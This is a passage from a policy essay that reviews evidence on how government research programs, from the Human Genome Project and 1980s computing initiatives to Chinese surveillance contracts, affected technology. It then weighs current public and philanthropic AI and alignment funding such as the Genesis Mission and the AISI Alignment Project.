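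These restrictions applied to each gene that Celera sequenced first until the public laboratories sequenced it too, which they had done for all such genes by 2003. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this arrangement to study how the restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were under Celera's terms for up to two years. Williams first compared these with 2,851 genes that the public laboratories sequenced in 2001, the year Celera released its draft.

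| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 | Gap after adjustment, as a share of the average for all genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers linking the gene to a trait or disease, from 2001 | 1.2 per gene | 2.1 per gene | 12–15% |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% | 28–35% |
| A well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% | 17–21% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% | 22–23% |

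The adjustment is needed because some public laboratories chose to start with genes of known medical importance, such as the one for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams adjusted for the number of papers on each gene before 2001 and, in one version, for the gene's location. This greatly reduced the gap in papers but had less effect on the other gaps.

Two further tests address this problem more directly. In the first, Williams followed each gene over time and found that Celera's terms reduced the number of papers by 0.11 a year, or 45 percent of the average. The second compared Celera's genes only with each other. The public laboratories re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier papers did not predict which genes came first. Research on the later group soon reached the same yearly rate, but knowledge about those genes was still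 behind years afterwards. Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced research and product development by 20 to 30 percent overall.

It's surprising that such short restrictions mattered, especially to academics, who could use the data for free. Williams suggests that the terms were unclear. One scientist didn't know whether she was allowed to share the data with her own graduate students. A company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which might then develop its own version.

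Some researchers may have worked on unrestricted genes instead, in which case the total loss was smaller than the difference between the groups. Williams also points out that the study doesn't measure any benefit Celera's entry may have had by speeding up sequencing.

Williams could not rule out that each year under Celera's terms permanently set back research on that gene by a year. If so, a rough calculation that counts the two groups as restricted for one and two years gives a total loss of about 2,300 years of research on single genes, or an average delay of one month across all 27,882 genes. Assuming all genes were equally valuable, Celera's entry did more good than its restrictions did harm if it made the average gene available more than a month sooner.

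The harm was small largely because of the public program. Celera controlled only 6 percent of genes, and everyone knew its control would end by 2003. Without a public competitor, a company could have controlled most of the genome for much longer, leaving researchers few unrestricted genes to study instead. The public project steered genomics mainly by preventing this.

Celera influenced the choice of method. At the White House press briefing (2000) after the announcement, Collins said that the public project was already sequencing the mouse by combining its own approach with Celera's.

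### A negotiated tie

The two sides announced their drafts on the same day because they had agreed to do so. Ari Patrinos, who ran the Department of Energy's genome research, invited Collins and Venter to his house for beer and pizza in May 2000, and they settled the arrangement over four meetings. President Clinton then praised both groups at the White House. The two sides also agreed to publish simultaneously. That December, Industry Week named Collins and Venter joint "Technology Leaders of the Year", according to NHGRI's *News Release Archive*.

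The shared announcement date was negotiated, so it does not show how close the race was. BioProcess Online described the public effort as months to years behind Celera at the time. Neither group had a complete genome, and the public laboratories had finished only about 20 percent to their own standard.

There is little sign that sharing the credit affected later research. The effects Williams found depended on who controlled the data for each gene, which the joint announcement didn't change. Competition for credit may have mattered more before the announcement, since neither group wanted to come second, which could have helped produce the draft sooner.

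### The claim of a 141-fold return

The most quoted estimate of the project's economic value, by the research organization Battelle (2011), is that genome sequencing and related research and industry generated $796 billion in American economic output between 1988 and 2010. The federal government spent $3.8 billion on the project, or $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars, which gives a ratio of output to spending of 141 to 1. The foundation of Life Technologies, a biotechnology company, paid for the study. Gitlin, a policy analyst at NHGRI, presented the ratio as a return on investment.

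Economists object that economic activity is not the same as benefit. In *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, Drake quotes Bruce Weinberg of Ohio State University, who points out that the study counts the salaries of the people who sequenced the genome as a gain, when those salaries were part of the cost. If these people had not worked in genomics, most would have done something else useful. Martin Grueber, a co-author of the report, acknowledged these opportunity costs but said the study had not tried to deal with them.

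The study also compares the project with a world in which nobody ever sequenced the genome, which is very hard to believe because Celera was sequencing it too. Suppose the project brought the genomics industry forward by two years. Without it, the industry would have reached its 2008 size in 2010, so the project's effect by 2010 would be roughly the last two years of activity. Battelle estimated 310,000 jobs in 2010, out of 3.8 million job-years since 1988. Two years at that level are about 16 percent of the total, which would reduce the ratio from 141 to about 23, even before subtracting the costs that Battelle counted as benefits.

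The first report also counted output until 2010 but left out federal spending on genomics after 2003. The 2013 update corrected this. According to United for Medical Research (2013), a coalition that campaigns for NIH funding, the update found $965 billion in output from $14.5 billion in federal research spending. That is about $67 of output per dollar spent, less than half the original ratio, though the estimated output had grown.

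*The Human Genome Project Is Responsbile for Eleventy Gajillion Dollars* (Mike the Mad Biologist, 2013) quotes a passage from *Nature* in which Robert Topel, an economist at the University of Chicago, made a more basic objection to the update. Topel thinks health research is valuable because it improves people's health, not because it adds output or jobs. On this view, Battelle's number could be too low as well as too high, because a cheap test that prevented many deaths would add very little to it.

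### Who made sequencing cheap

The machines that read DNA are closer to a general-purpose technology than the genome sequence, which was a single result. Medicine, farming and forensics all use them. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which uses NHGRI's figures, puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $95 million in 2001, and DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* puts it at $525 in 2022. If the cost had halved every two years, roughly the pace of progress in computer chips, it would have been about $66,000 in 2022.

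The timing makes it hard to give the Human Genome Project direct credit for most of the fall in sequencing costs. In 2006, three years after the project ended, a draft genome still cost about $14 million. The cost had fallen sevenfold in five years, only slightly faster than computer chips were improving. The steepest drop came around 2008, when laboratories adopted new machines that worked on different principles. Private companies sold these machines and have kept lowering the price of sequencing. Front Line Genomics reports that Illumina, the largest of these companies, claimed in 2024 that it could sequence a genome for as little as $200.

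Public money still contributed in at least two ways. Schloss's *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond* describes how NIH learned to fund new tools. Its usual reviewers tended to think laboratories should develop technology on the side, so the agency set up special panels, invited engineers and physicists to apply, and allowed grants to companies. Some calls were for specific tools, while others let researchers propose any technology useful for genomics. NHGRI began another series of sequencing technology grants in 2004, a few years before the steep drop in sequencing costs.

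The public laboratories also bought new machines early, reported faults to the manufacturers, and helped other laboratories use the improved versions. The military had done much the same for integrated circuits.

Neither fact shows how much later cheap sequencing would have come without public support. The market for it was large, and companies had good reasons to invest. Researchers could learn more by comparing companies that narrowly won NHGRI's technology grants with ones that narrowly lost, as Howell and colleagues did for the Air Force. For now, the most likely account is that public grants and purchases helped the technology through its early stages, when few others would pay, and that private competition produced most of the later fall in price.

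### What to fund when a company is already on the way

If a company is about to reach a goal anyway, a government can save money by paying only for what the company leaves out. Celera left out the finishing, which meant closing the gaps that remained in the draft. Its customers could already use most genes, and finishing was slow and cost the public project half as much as the entire draft. Biologists who wanted an accurate reference needed someone to pay for that work.

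Williams suggests that the government could also have bought open access by paying Celera a lump sum to release its genes. The price is uncertain, but Celera's fees give some idea. Venter named five pharmaceutical partners at the June 2000 briefing. If each paid $5 million to $15 million a year, two years of fees would come to $50 million to $150 million. That is no more than the public project spent on finishing, though Celera would also have wanted compensation for licenses and other customers.

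That price would have been low because the public laboratories were about to release the same genes for free. Drug companies knew this but paid for only a year or two of earlier access because, as Venter put it, "They didn't want to wait". Without a public program, Celera would have been selling the only copy of the human genome and could have charged far more. A public program can therefore be worth having even if it saves little time, as long as it limits what a private owner can charge and for how long.

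## Evaluations of earlier government programs in computing and AI

Battelle credited the Human Genome Project with nearly everything that followed it. Official evaluations of research programs are usually more careful, but most also lack a comparison group. Governments tend to rely on expert panels, participant surveys, and counts of papers and patents, all of which are prone to finding benefits.

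When Japan's Fifth Generation computer project reached its planned end in 1992, several foreign computer scientists evaluated it. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) judged it an outstanding success. He had lectured at the project's first conference and shared the project director's view that logic was the right basis for computing. Bibel admitted that readers might consider him biased, but asked what was wrong with sharing a vision. *Report on FGCS Project* came from an evaluator with ties to a similar European institute, and *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) came from one who had spent a year in Japan on a grant for visitors to the project. The evaluators were open about these ties, which would have been hard to avoid in such a small field.

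Bibel described four ways to judge a project. An accountant would judge it by its original plan, a journalist by public expectations, and an economist by its economic impact. Bibel preferred the fourth way, which compares the project with what would have happened without it, but he then listed things that had happened since 1982 without estimating which of them would have happened anyway.

In *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, Warren judged the Japanese project's research to be as good as that of three similar institutes in the United States, Germany and Sweden. But he also said that those institutes had largely followed the project's lead. If the project had chosen the wrong technology, some of them had chosen it too, so the comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake.

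In surveys, people who received money from a program, and may want more, report whether it helped. Their answers can show whether firms and universities worked together, but participants have little basis for saying how much later a technology would have arrived without the program.

Patent counts are more objective, but programs recruit firms that would have patented a lot anyway. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, Branstetter and Sakakibara collected data on about 145 research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. Before the average consortium began, its members were applying for about 1,200 patents a year in the technologies it targeted, so counting their later patents would make almost any consortium look productive.

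Branstetter and Sakakibara compared members of Japanese research consortia with similar firms that didn't join, before and after each consortium started. They found that consortia did best when they focused on basic research and when members had more to learn from one another. Consortia seemed to do worse when members competed in the same product markets, though the evidence for this was weaker. In an earlier paper, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), they found that firms that often took part spent more on research and were more productive at it. The consortia therefore seem to have increased private research on average, though this doesn't show whether any particular consortium worked.

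### Three programs of the 1980s

Japan announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981, and the American and British programs were partly responses to it. The costs in the table come from Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), and Keliher's *Policy-making in information technology* (1987).

| Program | Years | Cost | Technical bet |
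|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–92 | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Logic programming on parallel computers |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–93 | $1.0 billion | Machine intelligence, built from chips, parallel computers and AI software |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983–88 | £350 million | Joint research by firms and universities on chips, software, knowledge-based systems and computer interfaces |

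#### The Fifth Generation project

In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Given that Ann is Bob's mother, that Bob is Carl's father, and a definition of "grandparent", it can work out that Ann is Carl's grandparent without step-by-step instructions. The project's institute, ICOT, expected future computers to spend most of their time on this kind of reasoning. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes its plan to combine logic programming with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once.

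ICOT's main target was a machine that could make 100 million logical inferences per second. When Japan announced the project, the best systems managed about 40,000, so the target required a 2,500-fold increase. ICOT met the target, though Warren notes that its inferences were somewhat less powerful than those of Prolog, the standard logic programming language.

The evidence suggests that ICOT's project saved little time in hardware, because ordinary computers were improving quickly too. By 1992, advanced commercial processors had matched or beaten the specialized machines that ICOT built earlier in the project. Warren thought that commercial parallel computers might come close to ICOT's final machines if they ran the same software. Bibel conceded that general-purpose computers can catch up while engineers are still building a specialized one, but he expected specialization to win eventually.

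ICOT also gave up part of its original idea. Its language, KL1, required programmers to specify how to divide the work among processors. Warren considered this a mistake, because the appeal of logic programming was that programmers could describe the problem and leave more of the method to the computer. He partly blamed the plan, which set the phases, milestones and hardware ten years in advance and left little room for changes. Bibel thought that keeping the same goals for so long was one of the project's great virtues, since nobody could test the approach properly until the machines and basic software existed. Warren's criticism has held up better, because AI researchers later turned mostly to programs that learn from data, and a plan fixed in the early 1980s could hardly have allowed for that.

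Japan's Fifth Generation project steered research for a while. Warren credits it with a tremendous boost to logic programming around the world. But Bibel put its economic impact in 1992 at close to zero, and the designs from ICOT, the project's research institute, did not become the basis of later computers. The change of direction therefore seems to have been mostly temporary.

The best evidence of a lasting benefit is about skills. Companies lent ICOT young engineers for three years at a time and then took them back. Odagiri, Nakamura and Shibuya (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considered this a good way to spread knowledge in a country where researchers rarely changed employers. They thought spillovers were the project's most important benefit, but doubted that the project could be a model for later ones. But Warren points out that ICOT couldn't choose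 most of its staff and kept losing them. It was also an expensive way to train people. If about 100 engineers worked at ICOT at any one time, the project cost over $400,000 per engineer per year.

Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that Japan's Fifth Generation project shouldn't be criticized for failing commercially, because its goal was basic research for the international community. The government did release the software free of charge, which supports their argument. But foreign governments didn't see the project that way in 1981. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, recalls that the delegations at the project's first conference left believing that Japan might come to lead the world in computers. The European Commission responded with the ESPRIT program and Britain with Alvey. Treleaven writes that European companies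 and universities had previously had little contact, and that joint research then became the standard form of government support. The project may therefore have had more effect on European research policy than on computers.

#### Strategic Computing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had built ARPANET when it was called ARPA, ran Strategic Computing. According to Roland and Shiman, the two men who started the program disagreed about its approach. Robert Kahn, who conceived it, wanted to fund a broad base of technology and see which applications it made possible. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for specific products, so the plan promised a self-driving land vehicle, an automated assistant for pilots, and battle-planning software. Kahn and Cooper never resolved this disagreement, and DARPA tried at least eight management schemes in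 ten years.

Roland and Shiman conclude that the program set out to create machine intelligence but produced high-performance computing instead. The most disappointing parts of AI were computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), which had seemed the most promising. Researchers found no reliable way for a computer to interpret what a camera recorded, so DARPA canceled the vehicle. It also canceled the pilot's assistant, but the Navy did get useful planning software.

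Speech recognition met or exceeded the original goals. By the fall of 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in nearly real time. Charles Wayne, who managed this research from 1988, had every team test its system on the same recorded speech and brought the teams together each year to compare results. Shared tests like these later became the usual way to measure progress in machine learning. These inexpensive tests may have influenced AI research for longer than any of the program's machines did.

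The computers had mixed success. DARPA paid Intel to build a series of parallel machines, each adding one new component so that engineers could see what difference it made. Researchers liked one of them, the Delta, so much that a group of users raised money for a larger version, and DARPA then added $9.3 million. In May 1991 a Delta set a speed record of 8.6 billion calculations per second. Thinking Machines, another company that DARPA supported, later stopped making computers. Some people blamed this on DARPA's funding, which they said had shielded the company from the market for too long.

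It's hard to say how much sooner parallel supercomputers arrived because of the program. Conventional designs were approaching physical limits, so manufacturers had a good reason to try parallel ones anyway. The program probably put some unused capacity to use. Kahn believed that budget cuts in the mid-1970s had left the country with more computing talent than it was using, and if he was right, crowding out would have been mild. DARPA also funded MOSIS, a service that let university researchers have their own chip designs manufactured. Roland and Shiman count this kind of infrastructure among the program's clearest successes.

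Other claims for the program are weaker. America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, and some members of Congress had supported Strategic Computing to achieve this. But even some of the program's supporters thought the Japanese had been on the wrong path from the start. If they were right, part of the credit for America's lead belongs to Japan's mistakes rather than the program. Roland and Shiman also report a claim that DART, a program for planning military transport, contributed enough to the 1991 Gulf War to repay all the AI spending. DART did help move an Army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf, but Roland and Shiman give no calculation to support the claim about repayment. DART was also a late, modest addition to Strategic Computing.

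Gwern argues in *ARPA and SCI* that many of the program's goals were premature. This fits the version of the waiting-time model in which extra money saves little time until a missing component arrives. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, wonders what would have happened if the program had funded networks instead of AI, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support. The question is reasonable, but Berners-Lee did benefit from public money, because he worked at a publicly funded physics laboratory and built the web on top of the internet.

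No official evaluation of Strategic Computing followed. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history but withdrew its support before they finished. A DARPA office director reasoned that a favorable history would look like a whitewash, while the agency's enemies would use an unfavorable one against it. Roland had to file a freedom of information request to find out what the program cost.

#### Alvey

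A minister told the House of Lords in April 1983 that British industry had asked for a research program because it feared foreign competition (Hansard, 1983). The government paid for somewhat more than half of the resulting program, Alvey, and companies paid for the rest.

Alvey received much closer official scrutiny than Strategic Computing. The National Audit Office (1988) published a value-for-money report that March, three months before the program ended, when few of its results could have reached the market. The government also hired evaluators from two universities to follow the work as it happened. Guy and Georghiou (1989) described this approach in *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* while the evaluation was still under way. Evaluating a program in real time lets people state their expectations before they know the outcome, so the evaluators don't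 have to rely on memory. But it doesn't show what the companies would have done without the money.

The evaluators' final report, in 1991, was favorable about technical results and collaboration but found that Alvey had not made the industry more competitive. Brian Oakley, who had directed the program, largely agreed. He writes in *Look Back in Alvey* that it improved cooperation between companies and universities and created a pool of skilled people, but that supporting research is not enough to build a high-technology industry. As the program's director, Oakley had some interest in blaming what came after the research, but the industry's later history supports him. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies in the Fifth Generation project, bought most of ICL, Britain's largest computer manufacturer.

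Alvey changed skills and working habits, but there is little evidence that it made any technology arrive sooner. Some of its benefits may have gone to foreign companies that hired the people it trained.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Union began the Human Brain Project, a ten-year program. Its leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, wanted to simulate an entire human brain on a supercomputer, and had said in 2009 that this was possible within ten years.

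Many neuroscientists thought nobody knew enough about the brain to simulate it. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticized the Human Brain Project's management and narrow scope and threatened to boycott the project. The following year, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism. The project then changed its leadership and put more of its effort into brain atlases, databases and software that other researchers could use. It ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain, after spending about €600 million, roughly two-thirds of it from the European Union.

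The project produced thousands of papers and a shared research platform called EBRAINS. As with Alvey, it's hard to know how much of this the same scientists would have produced with ordinary grants. The revolt changed the plan about two years into the project, while ICOT kept to its main goals for a decade. Neuroscientists outside the project could object because they had enough standing and money of their own, which is an advantage of having diffuse funding alongside a directed program.

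### Steering by withdrawing money

Governments can also steer research by ending their support. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation in the decade or so before 1966, mostly to translate Russian. That year the ALPAC committee, led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, concluded that computers translated more slowly and less accurately than people, at about twice the cost, and that there was no shortage of human translators. It recommended more basic research on language and better tools for translators. Agencies then ended nearly all their support for machine translation, and funding stayed very low for over a decade.

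The cut in American funding after the committee's 1966 report probably delayed simpler machine translation systems by some years and had less effect on the methods that eventually worked. Groups in Canada, France and West Germany carried on, and from 1977 a Canadian system translated weather forecasts, which use a small vocabulary and simple sentences. None of these groups produced good general translation during the 1970s, which suggests that American research wasn't close to it in 1966, though the groups' small size weakens this evidence. Those later methods emerged around 1990, when IBM researchers had a computer learn translation statistically from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. This took far more computing power and machine-readable text than anyone had in 1966.

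In a similar episode in Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned a review of AI from the mathematician James Lighthill and published it in 1973. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but thought that work on general-purpose robots, which was supposed to connect the two, had achieved little. He argued that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities grows too fast. The council cut its support, and substantial AI research continued at only a few universities.

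The historian Jon Agar has shown that the council steered Lighthill toward its concerns before he wrote the report. If officials already had doubts about AI, some of the cuts might have happened without him, and blaming the report for them would be like crediting a program with progress that would have happened anyway. The delay is also hard to estimate by comparing Britain with the United States, because DARPA was cutting its own AI spending around the same time. Britain clearly lost some of its researchers and its early position in robotics. Hansard (1988) records that ten years later the government was funding AI again through Alvey, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

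### Small grants for neural networks

Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. They lost favor in the United States after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of the simplest kind. Roland and Shiman cite the writer Daniel Crevier's view that the book brought American neural network research to a virtual halt. They cite him while discussing how few institutions received DARPA's computing money. MIT was one of the main recipients. The opinions of a small group with so much influence over funding can steer a field even if nobody sets a policy.

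By a popular account, Canada then sustained research on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which has both public and private funding. In 2004 the institute began spending roughly half a million dollars a year on a small group of researchers led by Hinton, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two students entered a neural network in a contest to identify the objects in photographs. It was wrong 15 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up, and much of the field soon switched to neural networks.

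This story has the same selection problem as Ruttan's histories of military technology. A fair test would be to list everything that small, long-term grants supported in 2004 and see how much of it mattered later.

Other groups were close behind. LeCun had developed similar networks at Bell Labs, and banks were using them to read checks in the 1990s. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland won image-recognition contests in 2011 with neural networks that ran on graphics chips. Even Strategic Computing contributed. It had supported Carnegie Mellon University's work on NavLab, a research van that a small neural network learned to steer in 1989. By 2012 researchers could buy fast graphics chips made for video games and download over a million labeled photographs, so someone else would probably have had a similar success within a year or two.

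The claim that Canada in particular saved neural networks rests mostly on hindsight. The history better supports having many independent funders. The Swiss group also relied on public money, and neither the criticism in *Perceptrons* nor a skeptical official in Washington could cut off funding for researchers in Toronto or Lugano. This unplanned arrangement was close to what Arrow recommended.

The low cost of such programs also makes failures easier to accept. Hinton's program cost about $4 million over eight years, so Strategic Computing's budget could have paid for 250 programs of that size, even before adjusting for inflation. If only one of them had worked as well as Hinton's, the result would have compared favorably with what Strategic Computing achieved in AI. But the success in 2012 also depended on cheap, powerful chips, which cost far more than $4 million to develop, too much for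 a few small grants to cover.

### Government contracts and Chinese AI firms

China has spent far more on computing than any of the programs above. Its national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan (over $20 billion) in its first round, which started in 2014. The fund's effects are hard to isolate because American export controls after 2022 gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy domestic chips even without the fund.

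One part of China's AI policy, the contracts that police and other security agencies give to facial recognition companies, is easier to study. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines how winning these contracts affected the companies. A company that analyzes video for a city's police can use it to train its own software, and may then be able to use the same data or trained algorithm in a product that tracks customers around a shop. But police work could also crowd out commercial products by taking up the time of the company's engineers.

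Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies and matched them with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They counted each company's new software products in the official register and used a machine learning model to classify them as commercial, government or general-purpose.

Beraja and colleagues compared companies whose first security contract with the police gave them access to a lot of data with companies whose first contract gave them less. Comparing companies that won contracts with companies that didn't would be misleading, because a contract also brings money, prestige and political connections. They called a contract data-rich if the local government had bought more surveillance cameras per resident than the median. About 900 companies had a first contract of either kind. The method, an extension of difference in differences, measures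 how much each company's output changed after its first contract and whether the change was larger for the data-rich group.

| Extra products from a data-rich contract, compared with a data-scarce one | Over three years | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government software | 2.9 | 51.9% |

Companies also produced more commercial software after data-scarce contracts, so the difference between the two groups doesn't come from those companies neglecting their other customers. Data-rich contracts seem to have increased commercial work despite the extra work for the government.

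The companies that won data-rich contracts were older and better funded, with an average of $35 million in capital, compared with $20 million for the others. But the two groups' output had been growing at similar rates before their first contracts. The result also held when Beraja and colleagues adjusted for the companies' earlier productivity and the size of the contracts, left out Beijing and Shanghai, or left out companies working for governments in their home province, where they might have had personal connections. This evidence doesn't completely rule out the possibility that officials with many cameras were good at picking companies that were about to grow.

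The study's outcome measure is weaker than its research design. The model that sorted products by customer matched human labels only 72 percent of the time. Misclassifying government software as commercial could exaggerate the commercial gain, although stricter sorting didn't change the results. The number of products is also a poor measure of their quality or profits, though the result was similar for major releases alone.

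This is good evidence of crowding in, and it suggests some steering. About 60 percent of the extra products that Beraja and colleagues could assign to a type of customer were for the government, so the contracts moved companies toward surveillance while also increasing their commercial work. The study doesn't show that facial recognition as a whole advanced faster. A company with exclusive access to police video may have taken business from a rival without it, and Beraja and colleagues warn that favoring particular companies could discourage new ones from entering. Their estimates also leave out the privacy that people in the videos lost when the government gave companies access.

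## What the evidence implies for a state-led AI or alignment program

A government can try to make AI more capable or more widely used, which many companies already spend heavily to do. It can also fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Past programs suggest that public money could make more difference to alignment than to capability or adoption, though probably less than the small size of the alignment field would imply.

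### The Genesis Mission

The largest American program is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the Department of Energy leads. It aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade, rather than to build a more powerful general AI system. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* reports that the department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, called the mission "on par with" the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

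The more than $5 billion announced for the Genesis Mission combines commitments from more than 15 federal agencies and covers datasets and facilities as well as research awards (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). The Defense Department alone expected to provide over $1.5 billion, mostly in fiscal year 2027, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026).

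The 278 research projects that the Department of Energy selected in July are a much smaller part of the program. The largest will receive $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total, so the total is roughly $300 million. Universities lead 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). In October the department added $159 million for 12 larger projects, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

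Some of this money would have paid for science anyway. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that most of the Energy Department's share comes out of its regular budget, and that the mission's 26 challenges draw largely on existing projects at the national laboratories. But Congress provided $265 million in a 2025 law for AI work at the department, including its nuclear weapons agency.

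The broader budget is still in dispute. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The administration had asked for cuts of 46 percent to NASA's science programs and 13 percent to the Energy Department's Office of Science (AIP 2026, *The Week of April 20, 2026*). The House backed smaller cuts to NASA science and a 20 percent cut to the National Science Foundation, while the Senate's drafts would modestly increase funding for both (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Congress has until December 11 to agree on a budget or pass a stopgap.

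Darío Gil, who leads the Genesis Mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But AIP reports that the administration's budget request would cut one set of Earth system modeling programs by 76 percent and focus what remains on AI and the mission. If Congress agreed, that would move money from one topic to another within the same agency.

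The call for projects drew about 5,000 applications, compared with a few hundred for most of the department's major calls. This could mean that many scientists had good uses for AI and no way to pay for them. It could also mean that scientists presented work they already wanted to do as AI projects because other funding looked uncertain. In that case, the program would change their research less than the list of projects suggests.

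### Public and philanthropic money for alignment

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the first round, in which the institute received over 800 applications, asked 101 applicants for full proposals and funded 60 projects. Several governments, charities and companies provided the £27 million in funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some recipients also get computing resources and help from the institute's researchers.

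This is mostly diffuse funding. The institute chose the broad goal, but mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists proposed the projects. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, for example, are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

The UK AISI originally said another round would open in the summer. It is now unlikely to run a similar program in 2026 but expects to offer other academic grants, according to *The Alignment Project*.

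One philanthropic grant is more than four times as large as the project's first round. Resolution, a new nonprofit, will receive $108 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), plus up to $52 million more depending on its hiring and computing needs, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

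Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. It plans to pursue several approaches to alignment at once, combining mathematical theory with experiments and using AI to do much of the research. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of AISI, and other members of the team that ran the Alignment Project. Their departure may have contributed to AISI's decision not to repeat the project this year.

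### A Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI

Some American officials want something much more ambitious than Genesis. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI before anyone else. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such comparisons with nuclear weapons lead to misguided policy. One difference is that a company can release an AI model to the public, unlike a nuclear weapon, and much of the harm then depends on what users do with the model.

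The Manhattan Project is also a poor guide to managing AI research, because AI has many uses and companies already sell it. IFP makes a similar point about Genesis, which has 26 challenges, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single goal.

European proposals for a state-led AI program usually take CERN as their model. CERN is the physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries share because its accelerators are too expensive to build separately. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has proposed a European AI research council that would pool resources in the same way. The main detailed proposal is *CERN for AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. It argues that a pooled European effort could invent trustworthy AI, and that Europe can't rely on foreign companies or regulation for this.

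The laboratory would have to be very large. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that matching the leading companies by 2026 would take about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which contains two graphics processors. The European Commission instead plans to build four or five computing centers with about 100,000 processors each, according to Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash*. The total is similar, but many users would share the centers, so no single team could count on most of the processors. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an article on a research policy news site, argues that such initiatives fall far short of a real CERN.

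*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on LessWrong, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that the politically realistic version is a laboratory trying to catch up with American companies, that this would achieve little, and that an international inspection agency would be a better goal. Past evidence supports the doubt about catching up. CERN never had to compete with companies for its main results, because nobody could sell the Higgs boson. A European AI laboratory would compete for staff and chips with some of the richest companies in the world, which would keep improving their systems while it tried to catch up.

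### How large these programs are

NASA's budget peaked at about 0.7 percent of US GDP in the mid-1960s, with Apollo alone at about 0.4 percent of GDP. US GDP is now a little over $31 trillion, so the same shares would be about $220 billion a year for NASA and $125 billion for Apollo.

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US private investment in AI | $286 billion | 2025 |
| NASA's peak, as the same share of today's GDP | About $220 billion | Each year |
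| European computing centers | €20 billion | Whole plan |
| Genesis Mission, all federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Several years |
| Genesis Mission, Energy Department research projects | About $460 million | Up to several years |
| Resolution | Up to $160 million | Several years |
| Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | One round of grants |

Even if agencies spent the whole federal commitment to Genesis in a single year, it would be about 2 percent of NASA's peak annual spending in today's dollars and less than 2 percent of one year's private investment in AI. Coe's comparison with Apollo therefore can't be about money. Companies have pledged more than $800 million to the mission, but this includes non-cash contributions, such as $40 million in computing credits and AI access from Google.

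The more important difference from Apollo is the amount of private spending. Companies in the 1960s had little reason to pay for a Moon rocket, so NASA funded nearly the whole effort. A government AI program as large as NASA at its peak would still be smaller than private AI investment was in 2025.

### What a capabilities program could change

#### Speed

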